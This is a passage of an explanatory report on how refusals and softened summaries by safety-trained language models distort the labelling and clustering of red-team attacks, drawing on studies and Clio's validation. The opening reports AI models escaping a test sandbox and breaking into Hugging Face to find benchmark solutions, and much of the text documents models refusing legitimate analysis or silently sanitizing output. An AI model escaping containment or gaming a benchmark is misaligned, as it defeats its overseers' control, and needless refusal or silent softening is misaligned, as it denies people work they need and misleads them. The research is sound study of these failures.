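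At the time, Hugging Face did not know which model had powered the attack. It thought the attacker might have used a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. The company had been testing their hacking abilities on the ExploitGym benchmark. To measure them fully, it had reduced the models' tendency to refuse cyber tasks and left out the classifiers it uses in its products. The test environment was supposed to isolate the models from the internet, but they got out through a previously unknown flaw in an internal software service. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for the benchmark's solutions.

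OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) attributes the main intrusion to a research model that the company never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, also reproduced one of the exploits and copied some private evaluation data. The attacking models were therefore running without the kind of filter that stopped Hugging Face from analysing the attack.

Press accounts often blamed the models themselves for the blocked analysis. Rob T. Lee, a co-author of a post-mortem on the incident, wrote for SANS, a security training organization, that "the models refused". Kumari wrote in *Decoded* that the models could not distinguish an investigation from misuse. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, kept closer to the company's account and attributed the blocks to the providers' guardrails or filters.

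Hugging Face's wording suggests filters but is not conclusive, since people also use "guardrails" for a model's trained refusals. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, blurred the distinction in an interview reported by Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, complaining both of tools that refuse to examine malicious payloads and of flagged accounts. Hugging Face did not name the providers, publish the error messages or state how many requests it had sent. The case therefore shows that blocks can make a commercial model unusable for analysing an attack, but it gives no rate to apply to red-team labelling. Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in open models.

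What to do next depends on whether a filter or the model stopped the work. Rewording a prompt may change the model's answer without affecting the filter, while removing the filter doesn't change the model's training. Logan Kelly, on the blog of the software vendor Waxell, relays figures from an internal OpenAI test of high-risk cyber requests. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its standard safeguards and 2.0% without the system-level ones, so the model accounted for nearly all the failures. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. These requests asked for attacks rather than descriptions of them, and a filter might cause a larger share of the failures in labelling.

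Hugging Face said it was sharing its experience with the providers concerned, and stressed that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models. In response, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme, which relaxes some safeguards for vetted users, and encouraged other defenders to apply. OpenAI did not discuss the blocked requests in its announcement or say whether it had blocked any of them. Anthropic expanded a similar programme in October, but it is unclear whether Hugging Face's complaint influenced the expansion. Anthropic still warns in *Cyber Verification Program* that classifiers may interrupt malware analysis by users outside the programme.

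### Why a filter cannot verify a defender

Providers have a good reason not to unblock everyone who claims to be analysing an attack. A responder and an attacker can submit exactly the same exploit code, and a filter that sees only the text has no way of checking who sent it. The sender can add an explanation, but an attacker can write the same explanation. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, makes the difficulty precise:

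P(attacker | text, claim) / P(defender | text, claim) = [P(attacker | text) / P(defender | text)] × [P(claim | attacker, text) / P(claim | defender, text)].

The left side is the odds that the sender is an attacker, given the text and the claim to be a defender. The last factor compares how often attackers and defenders make that claim. If both make it equally often, the factor is 1 and the claim doesn't change the odds. Anyone can type "I am investigating an incident", so an attacker who learns that it works will use it. An identity check is more informative because an attacker will find it harder to pass.

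The analysis itself may also help an attacker. An intruder with a stolen log could use a list of its credentials just as a responder could, and someone whose malware had failed might ask a model to explain the code. OpenAI says in its explanation of the GPT-5.3-Codex rules that the knowledge behind malware analysis and vulnerability research can serve both defence and attack.

Providers are also under pressure to keep their filters strict. In June 2026, as Forlini recounts, the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports that someone had bypassed Fable's cyber safeguards. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant to such attempts. Security expert Katie Moussouris argued that any fix would make the model less useful to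 defenders. A month later David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, cited the Hugging Face case as proof that guardrails had harmed defensive security.

Verification in advance avoids some of this conflict, but it takes time. Anthropic aims to respond to applications within seven business days, and the attack on Hugging Face spread over a weekend, so a responder would have to apply before an incident. Red-team researchers can usually wait because their attacks are already recorded.

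Labelling should also be easier to permit than incident response, because a filter that judged only the reply could allow a harmless one-sentence summary. But a filter that checks the request may block it for containing an attack before the labelling model writes anything.

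## How descriptions become euphemisms

Even when no filter intervenes and the labelling model answers, it may sanitize its summary of an attack. A program that checks for refusals will accept that summary. A person would notice the problem only by comparing the summary with the attack itself, and labelling models are meant to save people from reading the attacks.

### Four forms of softening

Suppose one of the 400 attackers in the bank example is unusually frank. He asks the target model for a text message that appears to come from a bank's fraud department and frightens a customer into sending her passcode, and he adds that he wants to empty her account. A labelling model could soften its description of this request in at least four ways.

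A safety-trained model labeling a scam request could use milder words: "The user wanted a message in a bank's name, without the bank's consent, to encourage a customer to share her passcode and let him access her account." This description keeps all the facts but replaces "frighten" with "encourage" and "empty" with "access". A careful reader can still tell that the request is for a scam.

A description could become a euphemism by naming a broader category, as in "The user wanted help with a misleading financial message." That is true, but it would also describe a fake investment offer or an exaggerated loan advertisement. This was the most common failure in Clio's titles for flagged conversations.

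A summary can also omit the attacker's aim, as in "The user wanted a text message in which a bank's fraud department asks a customer to reply with her passcode." This describes the message precisely but leaves out that the sender is not the bank and wants to rob the customer.

Finally, the summary could falsely leave open whether the request was harmful: "The user wanted a bank message asking for a passcode, which could serve to train staff or to deceive customers." That wording might be appropriate if the attacker had given no reason, but this attacker gave one that settles the question.

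Every two-sentence summary has to omit and generalize, so a missing detail doesn't prove that the model avoided it. Softening is a more likely explanation if harmful details disappear more often than harmless ones, as when a model reduces "a scam text in a bank's name" to "a financial message" but keeps "a birthday invitation in the style of a pirate" intact.

Safety training may lead a model to soften its descriptions of harmful material. If the training rewards replies for being both helpful and harmless, a mild summary could score well on both, because it completes the task and contains little that sounds harmful.

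### Paraphrases that lose the insult

In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) measured how much GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, softened sentences when asked to paraphrase them. They used the July 2024 version, and their prompt did not mention tone.

The researchers collected 599 expressions from dictionaries of slang and offensive language, focusing on racist, homophobic, transphobic and misogynistic terms. They took 23,347 sentences containing these expressions from a large collection of English web pages and asked GPT-4o mini to paraphrase each one three times. The model directly refused 232 of the 70,041 requests, or 0.3%, so someone counting only refusals would conclude that it had almost no trouble with the material.

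Ten native English speakers with research or teaching experience in linguistics then rated a sample of 1,250 original sentences and one paraphrase of each. They did not know which sentences were originals. They chose between four classes, numbered here from least to most sensitive:

1. Formal or polite: respectful or refined language.
2. Informal: casual language that is not offensive.
3. Derogatory: language that insults or demeans a person or group.
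4. Taboo: profane or obscene language that people generally consider highly offensive.

For each class c, Ferrara and colleagues calculated the average shift

Δ_c = (1/N_c) Σ (ĉ − c),

where ĉ is the class of a paraphrase, c is the class of its original, and N_c is the number of paraphrases of originals in class c. A negative value means that the paraphrases were milder.

| Class of the original | Paraphrases in the same class | Average shift |
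|---|---|---|
| Formal or polite | 87.1% | +0.16 |
| Informal | 51.8% | −0.38 |
| Derogatory | 37.9% | −0.87 |
| Taboo | 15.6% | −1.7 |

When paraphrased, 51.6% of the taboo sentences became informal, two classes lower, and 58.9% of the derogatory sentences became informal or polite. One original sentence addressed its reader with a homophobic slur and asked a crude question about HIV. One paraphrase kept the question but began "Hello, individual", so nobody who read only the paraphrase would know that the writer had insulted anyone.

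Random inconsistency between raters could produce part of this pattern. A taboo sentence is already in the highest class, so inconsistency can only move its paraphrase down. But the same inconsistency would move other pairs up, and the two directions should roughly balance over the whole sample. The researchers checked this with Bowker's test, which compares the number of moves from each class to another with the number in the opposite direction. The result (χ² = 138.3 with 6 degrees of freedom, p < 0.0001) rules out random inconsistency as the whole explanation.

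Ferrara and colleagues' suggestion that safety training caused the shift is less certain, because they had no other paraphraser for comparison, such as a person or a model without safety training. A human paraphraser might also lose many slurs, since paraphrasing means replacing words and a slur has few close synonyms that are equally offensive. The study also covers only one model, which is now more than two years old.

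The four classes mostly describe how a sentence sounds, but a label has to convey what an attack was about. "The user asked for jokes that demean Black people" is polite in tone and clear. A labelling model can avoid every offensive word without sanitizing anything if its label describes what those words did. The paraphrase beginning "Hello, individual" fails because it removes the slur without indicating that there was one.

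Ferrara and colleagues also tested whether software could replace the human raters. Six open-weight models classified the same sentences, and even the most accurate, Gemma 2 9B, agreed with the experts on only 52%. The models' estimates of the softening also varied widely. Taboo sentences dropped by an average of 0.60 classes in Qwen 2.5's ratings and 2.33 in Llama 3.1's, compared with 1.7 in the experts' ratings. A researcher who used one of these models to find softened summaries could miss much of the problem or overestimate it, depending on the model.

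### Harder to score than a refusal

*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports similar difficulties with much newer models. The study examined translation and summarization for the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, whose staff use language models to draft both. The court's criminal rulings can describe violent and sexual offences in detail, and a faithful summary has to do so too, just as a red-team label has to state what an attacker wanted.

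The researchers selected 100 of the most severe passages from published rulings, 89 of them about sexual offences or content involving minors. They combined these passages with different tasks and languages to make 5,200 prompts, and ran each prompt three times on each of five open-weight models. Three other language models judged the replies.

GPT-OSS 20B refused to write 14.7% of the summaries and never added a disclaimer. Gemma 4 31B almost never refused but added disclaimers to 26.5% of its translations, and to 41.2% of those into English. Qwen3 32B did neither. The passages were unusually severe, so these rates would be lower in the court's everyday work.

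Wuhrmann and colleagues also tried to score sanitization but dropped it when comparing models because the judges did not score it consistently. The judges agreed almost perfectly on refusals, with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.98 (1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), and less closely on disclaimers, with a kappa between 0.75 and 0.80. Without a reliable sanitization score, a clean record like Qwen3's does not show whether the model described the offences fully.

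The difference in agreement makes sense because a judge can usually recognize a refusal or a disclaimer from the reply alone, but to recognize sanitization it has to compare the reply with the source and decide which omissions matter. Two careful people could disagree about whether "sexual assault" adequately summarizes a page of graphic testimony. The judges may also tend to soften language themselves, though the study did not test this.

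*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes models that condense the requested text in "neutral" language or remove the problematic parts, sometimes giving the impression that they have complied in full. Removing parts was most common in GPT-5's replies. In one case, the model declined to repeat the Wikipedia page on the "Weinstein effect", which lists people accused of sexual harassment or assault, because the allegations could be defamatory. It offered a "neutral overview" instead, without explaining what was not neutral about the page. The model disclosed that substitution, but if a labelling model did the same silently, its output would not show that anything had been changed.

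*LLM-based Semantic Augmentation for Harmful Content Detection* (2025) reports a similar problem with hateful memes. A simple request to clean up and explain their text often led to a refusal or a filtered version without the profanity and hateful framing that a hate-speech classifier has to learn from.

Models can also overstate sensitive content. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) found that Claude and GPT-4o mentioned sexual content in 78% to 97% of their responses about restricted books, although only 60% to 70% of the books contained any. They mentioned violence more often for unrestricted books, which included classics such as *War and Peace*. A model that has learned to warn about a subject may therefore exaggerate it. When labeling red-team attacks, such a model could give sexual titles to attacks with a minor sexual element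 and vague titles to other kinds of attack.

### Neutral labels for partisan posts

*A bias towards neutrality?* (Rogers and Zhang, 2025) examines whether models with stronger safety training, or "guardrails", are more likely to label partisan text as neutral. The study builds on two earlier ones.

Rogers and Zhang collected more than 14,000 posts about the war in Ukraine, dated February 2022 to July 2023, from Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. They asked GPT-3.5 to summarize each post's narrative in at most twenty words and label its stance as pro-Russian, pro-Ukrainian or neutral. This task is close to what a model does when it labels an attack. The prompt explained some of the slang, such as a word for "squid" that pro-Russian users apply to Ukrainian soldiers, and defined neutral posts as factual updates that assign no blame.

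GPT-3.5 labelled most posts neutral. The researchers reviewed its labels with subject experts and corrected those they considered wrong, mostly from neutral to pro-Russian. One post told of a man who had left his wife and children for a Ukrainian refugee. The experts saw it as a personal story told to stigmatize refugees, but GPT-3.5 summarized the events without mentioning that purpose and labelled the post neutral.

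The correction changed the overall finding. GPT-3.5's labels indicated that opinion on Weibo was mostly neutral, which matched the Chinese government's official position, but the experts' labels indicated that Weibo was amplifying Russian propaganda.

The second study, by Leidinger and Rogers, ranked models by how often they refused to complete sentences that invite stereotypes, such as "why are older men". The sentences covered more than 170 social groups. Llama-2 refused most often, and Mistral-7b also refused a majority. Qwen-1.5 refused fewer than half, and Falcon-7b refused far fewer. Falcon often completed the stereotype and then added a comment disavowing it.

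For the 2025 study, Rogers and Zhang gave these four models the Weibo posts and the original prompt. All four labelled most posts neutral, although the experts had found most of them pro-Russian. Llama-2 used the neutral label most often, followed by Mistral, Qwen and Falcon, the same order as in the refusal test. But the models differed only slightly in how often they used it, and much less than they did in refusals.

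### Rival explanations of the neutral labels

The matching order is some evidence that guardrails have an effect. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so two unrelated rankings would match completely about 4% of the time. But the differences are so small that a second run or another sample of posts might have swapped two adjacent models. The models also come from different companies and differ in their training data and much else besides guardrails, so another property could have produced the same order.

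The size of the effect is a bigger problem. As a rough model, suppose that

N = a + b·g,

where N is the share of posts that a model labels neutral, g is the strength of its guardrails, b is the effect of the guardrails, and a is the share it would label neutral without any. Falcon had by far the weakest guardrails but still labelled most posts neutral. On this simple model, a is large and b is small, so guardrails explain little of the neutrality. It remains possible that even light safety training produces most of the effect and further training adds little. Testing that would require a model without safety training, ideally an earlier version of one of the four, and Rogers and Zhang did not include one.

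Weak comprehension could account for many of the neutral labels. The study includes the four models' summaries of five posts that GPT-3.5 had labelled neutral and the experts had labelled pro-Russian. One post concerned a Ukrainian whom Russian forces had captured after he insulted the mother of a dead Russian soldier. In Llama-2's summary, the Russians captured the mother. In Qwen's, someone insulted the mother of a Ukrainian soldier. Mistral and Falcon gave similar accounts, but Mistral labelled the post pro-Russian and Falcon pro-Ukrainian.

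Across the five posts, the four models gave nine neutral labels, eight pro-Russian and three pro-Ukrainian. Misreading, unlike a tendency towards neutrality, can explain the three pro-Ukrainian labels. A model that cannot follow Chinese political slang may also choose "neutral" because it finds no clear sign of either side. The prompt did not let the models answer "I don't know", a limitation Rogers and Zhang acknowledge.

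The definition of "neutral" may also have contributed. Another of the five posts reported that Hungary refused to support sanctions on Russian nuclear energy. Three of the four models labelled it neutral, which followed the instructions because the post is a factual update that assigns no blame. The experts recognized it as part of a wider pattern of posts criticizing Western sanctions, but a model that judges a single post may lack the context to identify that pattern.

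Researchers could help separate these explanations by giving the models partisan posts on a harmless subject, such as football, written in slang of similar difficulty. If the models also labelled those posts neutral, comprehension or the definition would be the likelier cause. If they labelled only posts about war and politics neutral, safety training would be a stronger candidate.

For red-team labelling, the study is most useful as a warning about agreement between models. Rogers and Zhang fear that researchers will skip the human check when several models agree on a label. In their data, most labels from all five models leaned the same way, and the experts disagreed with them. A second labelling model that confirms a mild summary may share the first one's weakness, whether caution or poor reading.

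### Softening on purpose

Sometimes a product's designers want softer summaries. For *Policy Maps*, Lam, Bigham and colleagues (2025) asked twelve AI safety practitioners at Apple to write rules for a hypothetical feature that summarizes an email or text message in one sentence. The practitioners worked with 400 messages written by red-teamers, and their rules reflect their own views rather than Apple's policy. Each rule linked a kind of content to an action, such as blocking the summary or suppressing part of it.

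One of the 24 rules, "Suppress hurtful names in summaries", barred the model from repeating insults from the original message. Other rules suppressed graphic violence in messages that mention death, or blocked summaries of sexual harassment altogether.

Lam and colleagues also showed how suppression changes summaries by adjusting Llama 3 8B with up to five rewritten examples for each kind of content. Before the change, the model summarized one message as describing a photo of a blood-covered woman with a chainsaw standing over a severed head. Afterwards, the summary replaced these details with the broader phrase "a violent picture". Another original summary included the sender's claim that the Falkland Islands belong to Argentina and the reasons for it. One adjusted version left out that position and said only that the sender was sharing information about the islands and discussing the British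 claim.

Across all the tests, a separate model still found the unwanted content in 31% of summaries, down from 72%. This drop is a success for the feature but would be a serious fault in a labelling model.

Some participants saw that softening could be dangerous even in a message app. One wrote a rule called "Do not block threats", which shows a warning but keeps the summary, because people need to know when someone is threatening them. Another wanted no summaries of disinformation, because users could read the full message and judge for themselves. That reasoning works when users can open the original with one tap. An analyst with thousands of clusters will never open most of the conversations, so a detail missing from the summary is usually lost.

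Softening can also protect the people who have to read harmful material. *HateBuffer* (2025) presents a tool for content moderators that uses a language model to paraphrase offensive expressions in hate speech. It draws on research suggesting that euphemisms create emotional distance and that offensive text can affect readers for some time afterwards. Red-team analysts may need the same protection, but they also have to tell a crude joke from a call for violence, and a milder paraphrase can make the two look alike.

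A developer training a model for products like these may teach it to leave out insults or gory details by default. A researcher who later uses the model to label attacks could then get softened summaries without asking for them, and might blame safety training in general when the cause was a specific product decision.

### Privacy and the assumption of good faith

The researcher's own prompt can also cause the labeling model to omit important details. Clio's rule against identifying details suits private conversations, but in an attack those details can be part of the harm. Suppose an attacker gives the target model a woman's full name and workplace and asks it to work out her daily route home. A labeling model that only deletes the identifying details might write that the user "asked for help planning a route". It could instead write that the user "asked for the daily movements of a named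 private individual", which protects her just as well and still describes the attack.

A better summary replaces the private detail with a description of its kind. An instruction that lists only what to leave out doesn't cover this replacement. Even a good replacement loses some information. If fifty attackers all target the same hospital, summaries that say "a hospital" hide the fact that the attackers share a target.

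Privacy instructions may also be unnecessary for some red-team data. If testers made up all the names and addresses, reusing a prompt designed for customer conversations can remove these details without protecting anyone. Researchers should still check first, because testers sometimes use real people's names, and recorded replies from the target model can contain real personal data.

An instruction to assume neither good nor bad faith can cause similar losses, though it is sensibly meant to stop the labelling model from inventing a motive. Some of the bank attackers said they needed the scam message for a novel. The model cannot verify this, so it should report the request and the claim without accepting the excuse or accusing the user of lying: "The user asked for a text impersonating a bank to obtain a passcode, and said it was for a novel."

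An instruction not to assume motives does harm when the model treats every mention of a motive as an assumption. If an attacker says he wants to empty a customer's account, the model can repeat this without judging his character, but a cautious model may leave it out or add an innocent alternative for balance. It may also omit or soften what a request plainly implies. A text that falsely claims to come from a bank and asks for a passcode is deceptive whatever its author intends, so the model can call it deceptive in its summary.

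In a red-team collection, an attacker's good faith is only partly relevant, because the person who wrote the attack may be a paid tester with no wish to rob anyone. The analyst needs to know what the target model was supposed to produce and what harm that output could do. A labelling model can state both without deciding whether the attacker was sincere.

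## How refusals and mild summaries distort clusters and their names

A refusal or a mild summary misrepresents only one attack, but clustering spreads the error to how other attacks are grouped and named. The algorithm places each summary by comparing it with the others, and the naming model then describes whole groups.

### Refusals that end up together

Suppose the labelling model refuses to summarize 40 of the 400 bank conversations, and the pipeline stores the refusals as summaries. The model also refuses to summarize some attacks about drug synthesis, stalking and racist jokes. These attacks have little in common, but nearly all the refusals are similar apologies, so their vectors lie close together and k-means is likely to put them in one cluster. The naming model, given fifty of these apologies, might call the cluster "Decline requests for harmful content". That name fits the texts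 in the cluster but doesn't describe the attacks.

The number of refusals that cluster together this way depends on their wording. "I can't help with creating fraudulent messages" mentions fraud, so it may land near the properly summarized scams. A refusal like "I can't assist with that request" names no subject, so its nearest neighbours will be other refusals.

A cluster of the labelling model's own refusals may also contain correct summaries of refusals by the target model. The prompt that Tamkin and colleagues wrote for Clio's first stage, for example, includes a sample answer in which a user asks how to make anthrax and the AI system refuses. When the two kinds are mixed, an analyst cannot tell from the cluster's title whether the target model resisted the attacks or the labelling failed.

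Other clustering algorithms do not necessarily help. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) grouped posts that moderators of the social network Bluesky had labelled as harmful. They used HDBSCAN, which forms clusters only where texts lie densely together and treats the rest as noise, and they left the noise out of their analysis. HDBSCAN would probably keep near-identical refusals as a cluster, because they lie so close together, but it might discard a rare and unusual attack as noise.

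Refusals can also make a small cluster disappear. To protect privacy, Clio normally discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts. Anthropic switches this rule off when it investigates abuse, but a researcher who copies the standard design might leave it on. If the minimum were 20 conversations and the labelling model refused 12 of 30 attacks of a new type, the other 18 would be discarded for falling below the minimum, even though the model had summarized them well.

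### Where mild summaries go

A mild summary keeps its subject, so it tends to move towards harmless texts about the same thing. A simplified case shows when it changes cluster. Let μ_A be the centre of a cluster of bank scams and μ_B the centre of a cluster of genuine bank letters, and suppose softening has moved a scam summary x a fraction λ of the way from the first to the second:

x = (1 − λ)μ_A + λμ_B.

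If D is the distance between the centres, x lies λD from the scam centre and (1 − λ)D from the letter centre. K-means assigns it to the letters when λ exceeds one half. Real summaries rarely lie on a straight line between two centres, but the example shows that a smaller shift can change a summary's cluster when D is small. A scam text and a genuine bank letter both mention a bank, a customer and a passcode, and differ mainly in the deception. Their clusters are therefore close, and changing a few words may be enough to move a summary from one to the other.

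Singh and colleagues found that harmful and harmless texts can lie close together. For each of 336 posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful, they retrieved the most similar post without a label. Bluesky's published moderation rules flagged 47 of these neighbours, and human annotators judged another 36 unsafe. The remaining three quarters appeared harmless. The researchers had expected this because general-purpose vectors reflect everything about a post's topic and appearance, and harm is only one part of that. Their search excluded posts that Bluesky had labelled, so harmless posts were more likely to be the nearest match than in an ordinary collection.

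The outcome also depends on how many summaries the model softens. If it softens only a few of the bank scams, they may join a large cluster of genuine letters, where an analyst is unlikely to come across them. If it softens nearly all of them in the same way, they move together, and the cluster's centre moves with them (by p·d when a share p of the members shifts by a vector d). The cluster can then stay intact but get a name like "Draft banking communications", though an analyst who opened it would find the scams at once.

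A red-team collection may contain few genuine bank letters for the softened summaries of scams to cluster with. Mild summaries of different attacks may then cluster together instead. For example, "The user wanted information about a sensitive topic" could describe a question about poisons, a request for a stranger's address or a racist joke. A cluster of such summaries would have no better name than "Provide information on sensitive topics".

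### Names built on samples and on other names

The naming model receives summaries without the conversations behind them, so it cannot restore a missing detail. Under Clio's naming prompt, the name should reflect most of the summaries rather than one or two, so the model may also lose details that some summaries kept. Suppose scams make up 2% of a large cluster of bank letters and their summaries still hint at deception. A random sample of 50 summaries will include no scam summaries about 36% of the time and at most two about 92% of the time, so a naming model that follows its instructions would usually leave the scams out of the name. With samples of ten, the size Dziemian and colleagues used for their prompt-injection attacks, the scams would be absent from 82% of samples.

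The contrast examples, which normally make names more specific, can make this worse. Suppose the labelling model described half of the bank scams plainly and the other half mildly, and k-means put the halves in neighbouring clusters. The plain summaries would then be among the contrast examples for the mild cluster. To distinguish the cluster from them, the naming model might leave out the word "scam" and name it "Draft customer notices for banks".

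Clio builds its higher-level categories from the names and descriptions of lower-level clusters, so mild wording carries over. The prompts for this step include instructions to use specific names and to slightly prefer categories that clearly describe harmful behaviour, but the model can't apply that preference when the names and descriptions it receives don't mention harm. A cluster of scam messages named "Draft customer notices for banks" would probably go into a category like "Business correspondence". Most of the other clusters there would concern real business letters, so the category's name wouldn't mention scams either.

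Cluster names get broader at higher levels of the hierarchy, even when the labeling works properly. Tamkin and colleagues trace several conversations from a public dataset through three levels. One user asked how to reduce the load on a graphics processor, and another asked for concepts that are real to our knowledge but not in themselves, such as money and time. Both conversations were placed in the top-level category "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". A dangerous cluster with a vague name could be placed there too, and the category's title would still be accurate.

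Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a related method that the company used to monitor for abuse of Claude's ability to operate a computer. The method summarizes individual interactions and then summarizes those summaries, to help staff decide what to review. A mild description in the first summary would also carry over into the second.

### What dropped refusals do to the counts

A researcher can keep refusals out of the clusters by deleting them first. This changes the proportions of what remains if the labelling model refuses some kinds of material more often than others. Take a collection of N conversations. Let h be the true share of harmful ones, a the refusal rate for harmful conversations and b the rate for harmless ones. After deletion, Nh(1 − a) harmful and N(1 − h)(1 − b) harmless conversations remain, so the observed harmful share is

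h(1 − a) / [h(1 − a) + (1 − h)(1 − b)].

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of 10,000 conversations are harmful and that the model refuses to summarize 40% of the harmful ones and 1% of the others. Leaving out the refusals, 600 harmful and 8,910 harmless conversations remain, so the harmful share falls from 10% to about 6.3%. If the model also summarized a quarter of those 600 so mildly that they joined harmless clusters, an analyst would see only 450 harmful conversations, or about 4.7% of those remaining.

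The overall refusal rate in this example is only 4.9%, which a researcher might accept as a minor loss. But 400 of the 490 deleted conversations are harmful. The same formula written as odds shows what matters:

observed odds = true odds × (1 − a) / (1 − b).

If a and b are equal, the shares stay the same however often the model refuses. A model that refused 30% of everything would not change the shares, whereas the model in the example multiplies the odds by 0.61.

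Refusals at measured rates can cause larger distortions. In the BioFirewall test described earlier, deleting Claude Opus 4.8's refusals would leave 29 toxin stand-ins among 111 sequences, reducing their share from 50% to 26%.

In a red-team collection, where nearly everything is harmful, the overall harmful share can hardly change. The shares of the different kinds of attack can. If sᵢ is the true share of attack type i and aᵢ its refusal rate, the observed share is

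sᵢ(1 − aᵢ) / Σⱼ sⱼ(1 − aⱼ).

Here is another invented example:

| Type of attack | True share | Refusal rate | Share after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams | 50% | 2% | 60% |
| Hate speech | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| Biological weapons | 20% | 60% | 10% |

The model refuses a fifth of the hate speech, which is close to its average refusal rate, so hate speech keeps its share. Attacks concerning biological weapons lose half their share, so a developer who set priorities by cluster size would give those attacks too little attention.

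Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, measured the same effect in tests for bias. They asked three small open-weight models about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions, for example how the model would feel about renting them a room. Two models never refused. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. In a second set of prompts, which asked what action to take, it refused 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans. Researchers who test for bias often delete refusals before scoring the replies, which here would reduce the North Korean share of Llama's replies from half to 30% in the first set and 7% in the second.

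A program that deletes refusals can also miss some of them. Kashif and colleagues' program searched for phrases such as "I can't", but 20 of Llama's refusals used a curved apostrophe that it did not recognize. Without a correction, the program would have counted these refusals as answers. In the second set, Llama would then have appeared to refuse prompts about North Koreans only 1.15 times as often as those about Americans, when the true ratio was 1.76. A labelling pipeline with the same flaw would delete some refusals and cluster the rest.

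Keeping all the refusals did not solve the problem either. Kashif and colleagues ran them through seven automatic tests for biased language. A classifier trained on toxic comments flagged none of them, and a list of biased terms flagged fewer than 4%. A second word list flagged every refusal, but only because the list included the word "can". The other four tests used language models as judges. Two flagged most replies of any kind, so they could hardly distinguish between groups, and the other two usually rated refusals as unbiased. Including the refusals therefore often made the group that Llama refused more frequently look less badly treated. Similarly, if red-team researchers run a safety classifier on the summaries, a cluster of refused attacks could score among the safest in the collection.

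These examples depend on models refusing the worst material most often, which they usually but not always do. In one of the three datasets that Im and colleagues used to study detoxification, the messages that Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B refused were less toxic than average. Deleting those refusals would make the remaining messages look slightly more toxic than the full set.

### How accurate Clio was on harmful conversations

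Clio's validation is the most direct evidence on whether these distortions occur in practice. Tamkin and colleagues checked its main stages by hand, using random Claude.ai conversations and ones that Anthropic's safety tools had flagged. They also tested the system on synthetic conversations with known topics.

| Test | Ordinary data | Flagged or concerning data |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate conversation summaries | 93% of 100 | 98% of 100 |
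| Accurate cluster titles | 99% of 100 | 96% of 83 |
| Accurate higher-level titles | 95% | 99% |
| Synthetic conversations placed in the right category | 94% of 19,476 | 84% of 19,488 |

Titles for clusters of flagged conversations were less accurate than those for ordinary clusters, and their most common fault was being too generic about the harm, which fits the concern about vague names. But the difference is tiny, with one wrong title among 100 ordinary clusters and about three among 83 flagged ones. If four errors fell at random among the 183 clusters, three or more would land in the flagged set about 24% of the time.

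The summaries showed the opposite pattern, with seven errors on ordinary conversations and two on flagged ones. Most errors occurred in long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the user's requests but typically kept the more harmful ones, which is the opposite of softening. Higher-level titles were also more accurate on flagged data, with about one error compared with five on ordinary data. These differences are also small, but they don't support the idea that Clio generally described harmful conversations less accurately.

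The manual review may have missed some softening. Tamkin and colleagues' examples suggest that the reviewers compared cluster titles with summaries. If they did, a vague title would pass when the summaries were also vague. Vague higher-level titles could pass in the same way if the reviewers judged them by the names of the clusters below. Some of the flagged conversations were also harmless, since Anthropic's classifiers often flagged requests for résumé help, security-related programming questions and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. These subjects should not trigger evasive output, so accuracy on the harmful conversations could be lower than 96%.

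Reviewers also found that on average 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. Many of these mistakes were subtle, such as placing a request to analyse a stock in a cluster about business case studies. Claude also rated the 200 conversations from the summary check for potential harm on a scale from 1 to 5. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with those of human reviewers (1 would mean an identical order), so Claude and the reviewers usually agreed on which conversations were potentially more harmful.

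The synthetic test is the only one that measures errors accumulating across stages. Tamkin and colleagues chose 20 ordinary categories and 18 concerning ones, including illegal drug manufacturing and dangerous medical procedures at home. A helpful-only version of Claude divided them into narrower topics. Claude then wrote user prompts on these topics in 15 languages and continued the conversations. Clio summarized and clustered the conversations without access to the categories, then assigned each cluster to the category that seemed to fit best. For the ordinary set, random guessing would have been right 5% of the time.

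Clio misplaced about 1,170 ordinary conversations and 3,120 concerning ones. A gap of almost 2,000 is unlikely to be due to chance. Language differences are also unlikely to explain it, since both sets covered the same 15 languages and accuracy on the ordinary set was at least 92.7% in each. Tamkin and colleagues think Claude's evasiveness probably explains some of the gap, but they also offer two other explanations.

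The ten-point gap has two other possible causes besides evasive labelling. First, the same evasiveness had weakened the test conversations. If the researchers asked Claude for a prompt about making an illegal drug and it wrote a question about drug policy, Clio could describe the question correctly and the test would still count an error. Second, the concerning categories overlap. A conversation claiming that doctors are hiding a miracle cure could belong to "fringe conspiracy theories" or to "pseudoscientific health practices". The study did not measure how much each cause contributed, so the gap is an upper estimate of the effect of evasive labelling on this test.

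If errors at different stages were independent, multiplying the accuracies from the manual checks of summaries, placement and titles would give about 91% for flagged data and 89% for ordinary data. The synthetic test instead found much lower accuracy for flagged data than for ordinary data. Weak test conversations or errors that build on one another could explain the discrepancy, but the published results are not enough to separate the two explanations.

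All of these figures come from a developer evaluating its own system with models from 2024. Current models are more capable, but as the biology tests showed, some refuse certain legitimate tasks more often than others. A pipeline built today could therefore perform better or worse than Clio did, depending on the model and the material.

### Newer checks of model-written names

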